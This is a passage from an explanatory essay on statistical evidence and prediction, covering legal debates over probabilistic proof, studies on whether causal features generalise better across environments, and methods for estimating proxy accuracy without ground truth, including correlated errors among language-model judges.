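*Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* argues that high moral stakes can also make beliefs based on some racial generalisations easier to justify. This might happen in a hospital if a serious illness were common in one group but doctors were missing it, because wrongly assuming that a patient from that group was healthy would be more dangerous than wrongly suspecting the illness.

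### The case for relying on probability alone

Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistics can be enough for a conviction or a finding of liability. The simplest argument is that relying on statistics can lead to fewer mistakes than relying on witnesses. A court that held all 100 spectators liable would be wrong twice, while one that relied on witnesses whose accusations were right 70% of the time would be wrong about 30 times in 100. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, concludes that the moral objections to statistics amount to a desire to make the risk of error less obvious.

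Chiao explains the unease using only probability. A rule that holds everyone in the stands liable catches all 98 gatecrashers but clears neither of the two people who paid, so it doesn't distinguish between the two groups. Whether this is a serious defect depends partly on which population the court considers. Among everyone in town, being in the stands would distinguish gatecrashers from other people very well.

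Refusing to use statistics can also be unjust. In 1987 the US Supreme Court upheld Warren McCleskey's death sentence despite his evidence that killers of white victims in Georgia were far more likely to be sentenced to death. The court held that even if the statistical analysis was sound, it didn't show that any official had discriminated against him personally. Lewis Ross similarly argues that in cases of industrial and pharmaceutical negligence, a court that insists on individual evidence may leave the victim without compensation when several companies could have caused the injury and nobody can show which one did.

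The principle of total evidence only partly supports this side. It requires the court to put the probability that John climbed at 98%, but it doesn't determine whether 98% is enough to hold him liable.

### DNA matches

DNA is the hardest case for anyone who distrusts statistics. In a *cold hit*, investigators search a database for the profile from a crime scene and match it to someone not otherwise linked to the crime. The evidence against that person is mostly an estimate of how rare the profile is, but American courts have convicted people on little more.

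Enoch and colleagues can accept convictions based on a DNA cold hit alone, because if the suspect had not committed the crime, his DNA would most probably not have been at the scene. The incentive problem doesn't arise either, because people planning a crime can rarely know whether DNA from the scene will match theirs. Smith's test rules out these convictions, because two people can share a profile by chance and no further explanation is needed. Smith leaves open whether this is a reason to doubt the convictions or the test.

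Thomson's account depends on how rare the profile is. In her example, a witness describes a killer with a combination of features that one man in ten million has, and the defendant has them all. With a billion men in the world, about 100 fit the description, so without other evidence the probability that the defendant is the killer is 1%. If the features were so rare that he was almost certainly the only man who had them, Thomson would count the description as evidence about him in particular. The same reasoning would apply to a sufficiently rare DNA profile.

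### Why a witness also needs a base rate

The 1% in Thomson's example comes from combining the description with a *base rate*, which is how common something is before anyone considers the evidence about a particular case. Testimony needs one too. Suppose the witness at the rodeo says "he climbed" about 70% of the people who climbed and 30% of the people who paid. If $G$ means that John climbed and $W$ that she says he did, Bayes' rule gives

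$$P(G \mid W) = \frac{P(W \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(W \mid G)\,P(G) + P(W \mid \text{not } G)\,P(\text{not } G)}$$

If only two of the 100 spectators were gatecrashers, this is 0.7 × 0.02 / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98), or 4.5%. The same testimony implies very different probabilities in other crowds:

| Gatecrashers in the crowd | Probability that John climbed, given the testimony |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 70% |
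| 98% | 99.1% |

The witness's accusations are right 70% of the time only if half the crowd climbed the fence. Enoch and colleagues call a witness 70% reliable when about 30 of every 100 buses she attributes to a company belong to others, so their figure already includes a base rate. A court that accepts her testimony but refuses to consider what share of the crowd climbed the fence is therefore still relying on a group statistic, though perhaps one from a different group.

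### Blood pressure and postcode

Whether a blood pressure reading is sensitive to need depends on why the patient needs care. A patient who needs care for dangerously high blood pressure would have had a lower reading without that need. If the patient needs care for a broken hip, the reading would probably have been the same without the injury.

Postcode is almost never sensitive to need, because the same patient would most likely live at the same address if healthy. This holds even in a district where dirty air makes some residents ill. Smith's test also counts against postcode there, since a healthy resident of a polluted district needs no special explanation. Thomson's account is more favourable to postcode in that district, because the air would be a cause of the need, much as the party would be a cause of the crash.

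A model that doesn't use postcode as evidence about an individual still relies on group statistics. Estimating a patient's need from a high reading requires a figure for how common high need is among similar patients. If the model doesn't use the rate for the patient's district, it has to use the rate for some other group, such as all the hospital's patients.

### From verdicts to rankings

A court has to decide whether John is liable, while a hospital with a limited number of nurses only has to decide whom to call first. Enoch and colleagues accept that using statistics to allocate resources may not even seem suspicious. Chiao makes a related point about bail, where the judge has to decide whether a defendant poses an elevated risk, which statistics bear on directly, rather than whether he will flee.

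To apply the objections to a ranking, a critic would have to show that people treat a patient's position on the list as a settled fact about that patient. This could happen if staff stopped looking for signs of need in anyone below a cut-off, which is what Bolinger means by acceptance. An argument from moral encroachment would also have to show that a mistaken low rank wrongs the patient, perhaps because the model underrates the same district every year. The argument from incentives requires people to have some control over what the system predicts. It is weak for illness but could matter in lending, since borrowers gain less from repaying if their scores depend mainly on their neighbours.

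The critic would also have to compare the ranking with a realistic alternative. A court can dismiss the claim against John and leave things as they are, but a hospital that ignores postcode still has to choose which patients to call, and different patients will miss out.

Both sides of the philosophical dispute usually assume that the group statistic is correct. The rodeo's organisers can count the fares and the people in the seats, but the hospital has no way to count the people with high need in a district. Counting large bills instead wouldn't give it a figure equivalent to the rodeo's 98%.

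## Whether stable and causal cues do better in new environments

People who insist on stable or causal cues accept a less accurate model today because they expect it to predict better when conditions change. Defenders of the predictive view doubt that it does so in practice. Researchers can test this by training models in one environment and scoring them in another.

### Sixteen prediction tasks

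Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, ran this test on 16 tasks with tabular data. The models predicted, for example, whether someone had a diabetes diagnosis, voted in a presidential election or died in hospital. Each dataset divided naturally into environments. For one task, the models learned to predict people's income in other parts of the United States and were then tested on New England.

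Nastl and Hardt consulted published research and a doctor to sort the cues into overlapping sets:

- *Causal* cues almost certainly affect the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects them. For diabetes, these include education and past smoking.
- *Arguably causal* cues include all the causal ones, plus any that plausibly affect the target even if the target may also affect them. Body weight is an example, because diabetes treatment can change it.
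- *Anti-causal* cues are effects of the target, such as heart disease in people with diabetes.

The main comparison used about 42,000 models, whose settings were chosen without looking at the new environments. In all 16 tasks, models that used every available cue were the most accurate in both the old and the new environments, up to the margin of error. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy than causes-only models when moved to the new environments. The causes-only models lost less in only one task, predicting hospital deaths, where they simply predicted the more common outcome.

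The most surprising results came from cues that are effects of the target, which five tasks had. Used alone, these cues were no better than a constant guess in the old environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new ones. Yet adding them to the causes improved accuracy in the new environments in all five tasks.

The comparison with strictly causal cues is unfair because those sets were often tiny. In the two intensive-care tasks they contained 5 of 7,491 columns, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the causes-only models did little more than predict the majority outcome. The arguably causal cues allow a fairer comparison. In 15 of the 16 tasks, models that used them lost about as much accuracy in the new environment as models that used every cue, so even this comparison gives developers no reason to discard the remaining cues.

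Nastl and Hardt also checked whether sorting the cues differently would have changed the result, partly by testing hundreds of random subsets. Only one task, about students' answers in an online learning program, produced subsets that clearly beat the full set. All of those subsets left out the skill that a question tested, which is one of the most obvious causes in the study.

### Special methods against ordinary training

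Methods designed to find stable cues haven't done much better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), cited by Nastl and Hardt, compared many such methods on image datasets and found that none consistently beat ordinary training. Results on TableShift, a 2023 collection of tabular tasks, were similar. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) still describes inconsistent gains over ordinary training and attributes them to theories that assume more varied environments than developers usually have.

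*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) compared methods and sets of cues on eight TableShift tasks. The table gives average accuracy in the new environments. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the neural network both use ordinary training.

| Method | Causal cues | Arguably causal cues | All cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
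| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

These averages come from five random choices of settings and may understate how well IRM and V-REx can do, because both are sensitive to the weight on their penalties. Nastl and Hardt tuned the settings and found that the causal methods did about as well as ordinary models restricted to causal or arguably causal cues. The causal methods never did better than ordinary models that used the arguably causal cues.

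### Where ordinary models fail

The other side can point to cases where relying on every cue did serious damage, such as the pneumonia networks that learned to recognise hospitals. Nastl and Hardt mention another case, in which researchers trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital changed its record system in 2008, models that used the raw measurements became much less accurate. Models stayed surprisingly accurate if experts had first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity.

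In experiments, researchers can control how misleading a cue becomes. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) strengthened the link between colour and object type in training images from 0.75 to 0.9. Truck detection then improved by 4.2% on images with the same bias but fell by 21% on images without it.

Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, simulated a study that predicts lung cancer from smoking, diet and lung volume. In the simulation, lung volume did not cause cancer but correlated with the causes. Models that used all three cues did best on new people from the same population. Pichler and Hartig then simulated a randomised trial that broke the correlations between lung volume and the causes, and models that used only smoking and diet did better.

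Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka's *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) shows both the benefit and the drawback of stable cues. The researchers predicted which of two search algorithms would do better on a mathematical problem. These algorithms use only the ranking of candidate solutions, so stretching the scale of the scores while keeping their order doesn't affect how well the algorithms do, but it changes many of the features that a model might use to predict their performance. The table gives accuracy as $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

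| Features | Original problems | Stretched problems |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Only those that stretching can't change | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Recalculated from ranks | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Discarding the unstable features cut accuracy almost in half on the original problems but nearly doubled it on the stretched ones. Recalculating the features from ranks instead kept more useful information. Tanaka and colleagues could do this because they knew exactly which information the algorithms did not use, but hospitals rarely know that much about the sources of need.

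Other successes also depended on extra knowledge. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) improved on ordinary training by 38.9 percentage points on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, but it had a few unlabelled images from the new environment. Most of the rival methods in the same test gained little, and some did worse than ordinary training. *CAFE* (2026), which uses an approximate causal diagram to construct new features, kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its performance when it moved between states or years. It uses the diagram as a guide and still allows non-causal cues, so its success doesn't support a rule of using only causal cues.

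### How large a shift has to be

A small example can reconcile much of this evidence. Suppose a patient's need $T$ is the sum of a recorded cause $C$, such as illness, and hidden causes $U$. Past spending $E$ equals need plus noise $M$:

$$T = C + U, \qquad E = T + M$$

Let $U$ and $M$ each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let all three sources of variation be independent. The best prediction from the cause alone is $C$, with an average squared error of 1. Adding spending gives a better prediction,

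$$C + \tfrac{1}{2}(E - C)$$

with an error of 0.5. The weight is a half because $E - C$ equals $U + M$, and half of its variance comes from $U$.

Now suppose a new hospital has higher prices, which raise everyone's spending by $d$ without changing need. The model with both cues has an error of $0.5 + d^2/4$, while the causes-only model's error stays at 1. Suppose instead that prices stay the same but the hidden causes raise everyone's need by $d$. The model with both cues again has an error of $0.5 + d^2/4$, because spending reveals part of the increase. The causes-only model misses all of the increase, so its error is $1 + d^2$.

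| Size of shift $d$ | Both cues, either change | Causes only, prices rise | Causes only, hidden causes worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 1 | 10 |

If prices change, the causes-only model does better once $d$ exceeds about 1.4, or 1.4 times the usual noise in spending, but it never does better if the hidden causes change.

Nastl and Hardt found much the same in simulations with more cues, in which the noise had a standard deviation of 1 and they increased the shift from 0 to 10. Models that used all the cues did best unless the shift was strong and affected only effects of the target, in which case models that used only causes did better.

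This also explains why Nastl and Hardt say their findings don't contradict causal theory. The relevant theorem is that a model using all the true causes has the lowest worst-case error if environments can change the cues by any amount but not the mechanism that produces the target. It doesn't imply that such a model is best after a mild change, and it doesn't apply when important causes are missing from the data.

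Reddy and colleagues argue that missing causes are the main reason for the results on tabular data. For example, each American state has its own rules for food stamps, and a household's record may not include them. If those rules affect both household income and who gets food stamps, the relation between the two can differ from state to state. Other cues can then help by standing in for the missing rules. The evidence that hidden causes shift in these datasets is indirect. Reddy and colleagues infer the shifts from changes in the observed variables, and other changes could produce the same pattern.

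A study of critical-care patients fits this explanation. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) trained models on patients aged 75 or younger and tested them on older ones. Under the study's assumptions, the model that used only causal cues is optimal in the worst case, but a version that also used non-causal cues did better on the older patients.

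### Mild benchmarks and misleading averages

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks can't test whether stable cues do better, because the unstable cues don't change in ways that hurt the models relying on them. On these benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the old environment are usually more accurate in the new one too, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". If relying on unstable cues hurt accuracy in the new environment, the models that relied on them most should have done worse there than the others. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* similarly says that a useful test must reverse the non-causal correlations or make them much weaker.

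Zhou and colleagues reach the compatible conclusion that special methods have an advantage when an unstable cue is simple and shifts strongly, as colour does in the coloured digits, but may lose it when the changes are subtle. In their experiments, the advantage was small even with coloured digits. With 500 training images, IRM was right 72% of the time in the new environment, compared with 69% for ordinary training. With 2,000 images, the figures were 91% and 90%.

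The objection to mild benchmarks is fair but limited. A benchmark with a severe reversal shows which models still predict well after one, but not how often hospitals or lenders face one. Researchers can't estimate that frequency from datasets they kept because they contain reversals. They can't estimate it from Nastl and Hardt's tasks either, because those weren't a random sample of real uses.

Averages can also hide a severe failure. In the spending example, suppose nine hospitals see no change and a tenth has a price shift of 3. The model with both cues has an average error of 0.725 across the ten, lower than the causes-only model's 1, but its error at the tenth hospital is 2.75. Which model is better depends on whether the hospitals care about the total error or about avoiding a severe failure at any one of them.

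Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which the models that were better in the old environment did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of a test set. They link such failures to daylight in photographs from wildlife cameras. A search through enough examples may find some reversals by chance, so the finding is more convincing when the examples share a recognisable feature such as daylight.

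A model can be made more accurate for its worst-served group without losing much overall accuracy. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) moved a model between Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. Its method raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 64.2% to 68.3% on average, while overall accuracy barely changed. But in the move from Massachusetts to Michigan, the worst group's accuracy fell by 5.4 points.

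### When the score is only a recorded label

Most of these comparisons score models against recorded labels. In some tasks the label is the target. A hospital knows whether a patient died there, for example, and models with all the cues were the most accurate on that task too. In other tasks the label differs from the target, as with diabetes, where it records whether a person has been diagnosed. Nastl and Hardt class health insurance as an effect of diabetes, but insurance may also help people get diagnosed.

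If it does, using insurance as a cue could improve predictions of diagnoses in both old and new environments while making estimates of diabetes itself less accurate, as postcode did in the earlier example with medical bills. Nothing in the study shows that this happened, but its scores couldn't have revealed it.

The online learning task has a similar problem if the target is what students know. The program marks an answer as wrong when a student asks for a hint, so a model can score well by predicting who will ask for one.

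Severe shifts don't make the label more reliable. A model from the 1990s, which Nastl and Hardt also discuss, estimated the risk of death from pneumonia so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. In its data from 78 hospitals in 23 states, patients with asthma were less likely to die than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their risk. The target was the risk of dying *at home*, but the label recorded deaths under hospital care.

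Asthma might well have passed both rival tests. Its link to survival was probably stable, since the policy was common across hospitals, and it was causal, because asthma led to the treatment that saved people. The model would have looked safe if it had been tested at another hospital with the same policy.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would need a target that can be observed with extra work. Clinicians at many hospitals, chosen without regard to patterns in their data, could assess need in a random sample of patients every year. Researchers would sort the cues before seeing any results, then train models on all the cues, on causes only, and on causes and effects, and train others with the invariance methods. They would choose every model setting using only the older data.

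The study would have to run long enough to include some abrupt changes, such as new prices or a new record system. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for natural disruptions of this kind, such as a pandemic. Researchers could also remove a known cause from the inputs of some models to see whether non-causal cues then become more valuable, as Reddy and colleagues' explanation implies they would.

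Each model would get two sets of scores, one against next year's spending and one against the clinicians' assessments, with results for the average hospital, the worst hospital and the worst-served patients. If models that use all the cues predicted the assessments best even at the worst hospitals, accuracy would be a weak reason to exclude unstable cues. If they did best on average but failed badly after abrupt changes, the frequency of those changes would show how much accuracy is worth giving up to protect against such failures. If the models ranked differently on the two labels, the existing benchmarks would be a poor guide for any target that nobody observes.

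## Whether the hidden target can be recovered from its proxies

Having clinicians assess need at many hospitals would be expensive, and for some targets, no expert could assess them. Statisticians have therefore asked whether several imperfect proxies can replace one trustworthy answer, and sometimes they can. If the proxies make their mistakes independently, statisticians can estimate how accurate each one is from how often they agree, without seeing any correct answers.

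### Accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimate each observer's error rates in patient records even when the patient's true answer isn't available. Their model assumes that the observers' answers are conditionally independent given the truth.

Suppose half the patients in a group have high need. A hospital uses a nurse's home visit, a blood panel and last year's bill to make three separate yes-or-no judgments about whether each patient has high need. It doesn't know which judgments are right, but it can count how often they agree.

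| Pair | Agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse and blood panel | 74% | 0.48 |
| Nurse and bill | 66% | 0.32 |
| Blood panel and bill | 62% | 0.24 |

Code yes as +1 and no as −1, and let $T$ be the patient's true need and $v_i$ the verdict of proxy $i$. The product $v_i T$ is +1 when the proxy is right and −1 when it is wrong. Its average, $a_i$, is therefore the proxy's accuracy minus its error rate. For simplicity, assume that each proxy is equally accurate for high-need and low-need patients. Then, as Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) show in *Fast and Three-rious*,

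$$E[v_i v_j] = E[(v_i T)(v_j T)] = a_i a_j$$

The first step works because $T^2$ is always 1, and the second because the mistakes are independent. Each proxy's verdict is yes for half the patients, so the left side is also the correlation in the table. With $N$ for the nurse, $P$ for the panel and $B$ for the bill, the hospital has three equations and three unknowns:

$$a_N a_P = 0.48, \qquad a_N a_B = 0.32, \qquad a_P a_B = 0.24$$

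Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only the nurse:

$$a_N^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

So $a_N$ is 0.8, which means the nurse is right for 90% of patients. The same steps give 0.6 for the blood panel and 0.4 for the bill, or accuracies of 80% and 70%.

Two proxies wouldn't have been enough to work out how accurate each one is, because a correlation of 0.48 between the nurse and the panel could mean that they are right 90% and 80% of the time, or 100% and 74%, or about 85% each.

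Dawid and Skene find the error rates by estimating them repeatedly instead of using a formula. The algorithm can start by treating the majority verdict as the truth. In the example, the majority agrees with the nurse for 89% of patients, with the panel for 85% and with the bill for 77%. The algorithm takes these figures as accuracies, uses them to calculate how likely each patient is to have high need, and then re-estimates the accuracies from those probabilities. The next round gives 88%, 82% and 72%, and later rounds slowly approach the right answer.

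Fu and colleagues use the closed formula to produce training labels from crude rules. To find interviews with Bernie Sanders in television news, for example, an analyst might combine face recognition with a search for his name in the captions. With the formula, their software learned the rules' accuracies 170 times faster on average than earlier methods on tasks where the rules depend on each other in fairly simple ways.

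### Kruskal's theorem

The general result behind these calculations is a theorem Joseph Kruskal published in 1977. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, work out what it implies for hidden classes. Each proxy can be described by a table whose rows show how common each verdict is in each class. The nurse's table has the row (0.9, 0.1) for high need and (0.1, 0.9) for low need.

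The *Kruskal rank* of a table is the largest number $I$ such that any $I$ of its rows are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose there are $r$ classes, all of which occur, and three proxies that are conditionally independent given the class. The data then determine the size of each class and every proxy's error rates, up to the names of the classes, if

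$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \ge 2r + 2$$

With two classes, the ranks have to sum to at least 6. An informative yes-or-no proxy has a rank of 2, so three of them are just enough. A coin toss has the same row for both classes and a rank of 1, so adding it to two informative proxies doesn't help.

Distinguishing more classes takes more proxies, or proxies with more possible verdicts. If the hospital wants to distinguish low, medium and high need, the ranks have to sum to at least 8. Three yes-or-no proxies can reach only 6, but three proxies with three possible verdicts each can reach 9. Allman and colleagues prove that $2\lceil \log_2 r \rceil + 1$ yes-or-no proxies are enough to distinguish $r$ classes, except at error rates that would arise with probability zero. For three classes, the formula gives five proxies.

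A model can have more equations than unknowns and still have no unique solution. Four yes-or-no proxies of a three-class target give 15 independent frequencies for only 14 unknowns, yet infinitely many sets of error rates can fit the same frequencies. The theorem also takes the number of classes as given, so the analyst has to know in advance whether need has two classes or three.

### When two proxies share their mistakes

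The blood panel and the bill both depend on how often people see a doctor, so they may be wrong about the same patients. Suppose the three accuracies are still 90%, 80% and 70%, but the panel and the bill are now wrong together for 10% of patients instead of 6%. They then agree for 70% of patients, and their correlation rises from 0.24 to 0.40. An analyst who still assumes independent mistakes will calculate

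$$a_N = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.40}} \approx 0.62$$

and get the following accuracies:

| Proxy | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90% | 81% |
| Blood panel | 80% | 89% |
| Bill | 70% | 76% |

The nurse is the most accurate of the three, but the analyst's estimates no longer show this. The nurse disagrees with both of the others for 15% of patients. The estimates imply that the nurse is wrong in 85% of those cases, but the true figure is 40%.

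Data on more patients wouldn't reveal the problem, because three proxies with accuracies of 81%, 89% and 76% and fully independent mistakes would produce each of the eight possible combinations of verdicts exactly as often as these proxies do. The two situations differ only in how the verdicts relate to need, which nobody observes.

A further proxy can show that something is wrong. Suppose the hospital also asks a relative, who is right 75% of the time and whose mistakes are independent of everyone else's. The relative's verdicts have correlations of 0.40 with the nurse's, 0.30 with the panel's and 0.20 with the bill's. If all four proxies made independent mistakes, splitting them into two pairs and multiplying the two correlations would give the same number however the analyst paired them. The actual products are:

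| Pairing | Product of correlations |
|---|---|
| Nurse–panel and bill–relative | 0.48 × 0.20 = 0.096 |
| Nurse–bill and panel–relative | 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.096 |
| Nurse–relative and panel–bill | 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.160 |

The last product is too large, so some pair must share mistakes. That pair could be the panel and the bill, or it could be the nurse and the relative, perhaps because they talked during the visit. If it is the nurse and the relative, the nurse is right 81% of the time, the panel 89%, the bill 76% and the relative 69%. Both explanations fit all the data perfectly, but they imply different best proxies. Choosing between them requires knowing how the verdicts came about.

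Adding a fifth proxy with independent errors would make the first account simpler than its rival, which would then require three pairs of proxies to share errors instead of one. Preferring the simpler account is reasonable unless most of the proxies have a common source of error.

The independence assumption also limits which cues can be used as proxies. Effects of need may be independent of each other given need, but its causes usually aren't. Among high-need patients, chronic illness and recent injury are correlated even if they are unrelated in general, just as distance and need were among admitted patients. A set of proxies can therefore include at most one cause of need.

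### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models are inexpensive to add as proxies, but their mistakes are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 13% for random choices, and 60% of the time on the other, compared with 33% for random choices.

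Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more likely to be chosen than others. But a wrong answer that many models choose is also a shared source of error, and it distorts the calculation in the same way. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after accounting for shared developers and designs.

More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked panels of models which of two answers was better, using pairs with a trusted verdict. They convert the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between the errors of $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

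$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

The results for 400 pairs of answers were:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five open-weight ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

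Choosing models from different companies did little to make their errors more independent. Errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between the Gemini models. Mixing strong and weak models did make the errors more independent, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. A panel can therefore have a higher equivalent number of judges, which measures how much separate information it contains, and still be right less often.

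When the judges share errors, anyone without an answer key will overestimate their accuracy. Suppose three judges are each right 92% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. In a balanced yes-or-no task, the three-proxy formula would estimate each judge's accuracy at about 97%, implying an error rate less than half the true 8%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether better ways of combining verdicts could make up for the judges' shared errors. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. On the main set of 1,000 items, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for independent judges of the same individual accuracy. All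 nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

Dawid and Skene's method and a vote weighted by accuracy recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy across four datasets. Differences in difficulty, as measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 6.8% of the gap in the main test, even though Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed.

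Other subjects give similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Surprising events tend to make forecasters' errors correlate, but that applies to people as well as models.

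### Labelling texts without experts

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts and then analyse the labels. In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) propose a way to do this with three or more imperfect models and no expert labels. They relax Dawid and Skene's assumption by requiring the models' labels to be independent only among texts that have the same true label and the same observed features, such as length, style or difficulty. If every model makes more errors on long texts, an analyst can account for that by including length as a feature.

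The method first uses Kruskal's theorem to estimate each model's hit rate $h$, which is how often it labels a true case yes, and its false-alarm rate $f$, which is how often it labels any other case yes. It then replaces each label $X$, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, with

$$M = \frac{X - f}{h - f}$$

Suppose a model's hit rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 20%. A yes becomes 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, and a no becomes −0.2/0.7, or −0.29. Among true cases the average is 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and among the others it is 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0. The corrected labels are therefore right on average, although no single one of them is. With three models, the method combines them as

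$$M_1M_2 + M_1M_3 + M_2M_3 - 2M_1M_2M_3$$

which is also right on average and is less sensitive to small mistakes in the estimated rates.

A correction like this can recover facts about a population. The hospital could learn how common high need is in each district, but a corrected value of 1.14 doesn't show whether a particular patient has high need. For an individual, the error rates can give at most a probability of high need.

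Egami and Shin tested the method on 1,412 online complaints in China. Experts had already labeled which complaints accused prefecture officials of wrongdoing, and the test estimated how such accusations affected whether officials reported a complaint to their superiors. With the experts' labels, the estimated effect was −1.04 on the log-odds scale. With labels from one language model at a time, it ranged from −1.87 to −0.39. The method gave −0.84 without using any expert labels.

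Its confidence intervals, which should contain the experts' figure in 95% of repeated samples, contained it in 86%, compared with between 15% and 57% for single models. The intervals were still too narrow. Shared errors may be part of the reason, since two of the three models were GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Egami and Shin advise treating related models as one group and using at least three groups.

Egami and Shin also explain when the independence assumption can be tested. Three yes-or-no proxies of a two-class target produce seven independent frequencies, and the model has seven unknowns, so the data can't test the assumption. Four proxies allow six checks, but passing them doesn't prove independence. When the assumption is in serious doubt, Egami and Shin recommend paying experts to label at least a small sample.

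### Which class is which

The three equations for the nurse, the panel and the bill have a second solution, in which $a_N$, $a_P$ and $a_B$ are −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, because all the products stay the same. In this solution the proxies are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and the high-need and low-need patients are swapped. Adding more proxies cannot remove this ambiguity, because changing the sign of every $a$ and swapping the two classes always fits the data equally well.

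The analyst needs a further assumption, which Egami and Shin call an anchoring rule. It is usually enough to assume that one particular proxy's hit rate is higher than its false-alarm rate, and few people would object to assuming this about a nurse.

An anchoring rule identifies the high class but doesn't establish which trait the classes differ in. Suppose bills, appointments and prescriptions indicate easy access to a doctor with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, and are independent given access. Their correlations will be 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, as in the original example. The analyst's assumption that high-need patients have large bills more often than others will probably hold here too. The calculation will then divide patients by access, and the analyst will label the classes as high and low need. Adding more proxies of access would only confirm the result, for the same reason that convergent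 validity isn't enough without discriminant validity.

### Causal representation learning

In all of these methods, people choose the proxies and decide that one hidden variable lies behind them. *Causal representation learning* aims to find the hidden variables automatically. The 2021 paper *Toward Causal Representation Learning*, by Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues, describes this as discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations, such as the objects in a scene from the pixels of an image. A successful method applied to hospital records would separate need from access without anyone labelling either.

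Observations alone can't achieve this in general. Suppose need $Z_1$ and access $Z_2$ are independent and each follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Spending $X_1$ rises with both. Emergency visits $X_2$ rise with need but fall with access, because people who can see a doctor have fewer emergencies:

$$X_1 = Z_1 + Z_2, \qquad X_2 = Z_1 - Z_2$$

Now define two other variables:

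$$Z_1' = \frac{Z_1 + Z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad Z_2' = \frac{Z_1 - Z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

The variables $Z_1'$ and $Z_2'$ are also independent and normal, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They explain the record just as well, since $X_1 = \sqrt 2\, Z_1'$ and $X_2 = \sqrt 2\, Z_2'$. In this description, spending has one hidden cause and emergency visits have another, and neither cause is need. A patient with a need of 2 and access of 1 has hidden values of 2.12 and 0.71. Both descriptions would fit the data equally well even with an unlimited number of patients.

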